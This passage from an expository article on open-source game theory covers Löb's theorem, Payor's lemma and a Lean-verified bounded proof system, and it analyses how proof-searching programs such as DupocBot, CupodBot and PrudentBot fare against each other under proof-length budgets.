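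Demski does not know how to turn the lemma into a general decision procedure, and a program based on it can be exploited under some interpretations of the box. Suppose a program cooperates when □(□E → E) holds, and its opponent is DefectBot. PA refutes E, so the condition amounts to □¬□⊥. For ordinary provability that is false, by Gödel's second theorem, and the program defects. But some Rosser predicates satisfy conditions 1 and 2, and PA proves the corresponding consistency statement for them. If the box is such a predicate, the condition is true and the program cooperates with DefectBot. A probabilistic system that proves contradictions improbable, like the one in Armstrong's counterexample, has the same weakness. This design's protection against exploitation depends on Löb's theorem even though Payor's lemma does not, so a probabilistic version would need some other safeguard.

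### A proof system for actual budgets

Critch listed the properties the proof system should have but didn't specify a system. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) specifies a proof system and proves the outcomes in Lean 4, a language whose small kernel checks every proof.

Their system S is PA with two extra constants, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. They measure the length of a proof by the number of symbols in it and write numerals in binary. They prove a polynomial bound of degree 16 in place of Critch's linear E. This is enough because the argument applies the bound only to proofs far shorter than k.

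The formalization has about 159,000 lines, 96,000 of which prove this bounded form of condition 3. Language models wrote most of the code over about two months. The kernel checks each proof, so readers don't have to trust the models. They do have to trust the underlying logic library and ten definitions, which specify what a program is and how to measure a proof.

With the bounded Löb's theorem, S yields the result for FairBotₖ, which this literature calls DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). Two DupocBots cooperate for all large enough k. Löb's theorem can also produce defection. In 2022, Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell proposed a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and they expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot. Let p be "this program defects" and q be "its opponent defects". The program then defects if it finds a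 proof of p ∨ q. Any proof of p yields a proof of p ∨ q, so □p → p. By Löb's theorem, the program therefore defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot, when its proof budget is large enough.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

The same three authors had left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot with the same budget k. Without budgets, the outcome follows from the ranks, since DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates at every rank from 1 upwards. With budgets, the outcome could have depended on which program's proof was short enough.

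Duclaux and colleagues settle the question for S with a symmetry. Exchange the two action constants throughout a proof. The axioms of PA don't mention them, and S contains the action axiom in both orders, so the result is again a proof, with exactly the same length. The exchange also turns DupocBot's code into CupodBot's. (A numeral for a program's code would not change when the constants do, so they refer to programs by terms that contain the constants.)

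Suppose DupocBot finds a proof, within k symbols, that CupodBot cooperates with it.

1. Exchanging the actions gives a proof of the same length that DupocBot defects against CupodBot.
2. This is the proof CupodBot searches for, so CupodBot finds it and defects.
3. But S had proved that CupodBot cooperates, and S is sound, which is a contradiction.

So DupocBot finds no proof and defects. By the same symmetry, CupodBot finds no proof either, and cooperates. For every k, then, CupodBot does cooperate, but DupocBot cannot prove this within its budget.

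### Outcomes that depend on proof length

The formalization covers 78 pairings of twelve programs. It determines the outcome of 69 of them. For the other nine, it proves only what would follow from each possible answer to a question about the length of proofs.

These nine arise when one program has to prove that another program's search fails. For example, CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent's code is CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. Against DupocBot the search fails because the statement is false, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates, and to do that it must prove that a search of length k finds nothing.

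S can prove that by checking every candidate, but such a proof is enormously long, and no general shortcut fits within k symbols. To see why, take a program that looks for a proof within k symbols that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and S would have proved a falsehood. So it finds none and defects, which means the sentence "this program defects" is true but has no proof within k symbols.

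Whether a short proof exists in DupocBot's case is related to how long proofs of consistency statements must be. Let Con_S(n) be the statement that no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. S proves each of these statements. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proofs need at least nᵉ symbols for some e > 0, but nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough. If DupocBot finds its proof, about n symbols are enough and both programs cooperate. Otherwise, DupocBot defects while CupodTrollBot cooperates.

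PrudentBot raises the same question. Its second check uses PA + Con(PA) because PA can't prove that a search in PA fails. In a bounded program, the only substitute for the stronger theory is a larger budget. Barasz and colleagues said that all their theorems hold for bounded programs with the right parameters, which may be true if the second check gets a much larger budget than the first. When both checks use the same k, PrudentBot still defects against CooperateBot, but whether it cooperates with DupocBot or with a copy of itself depends on the unsolved problem.
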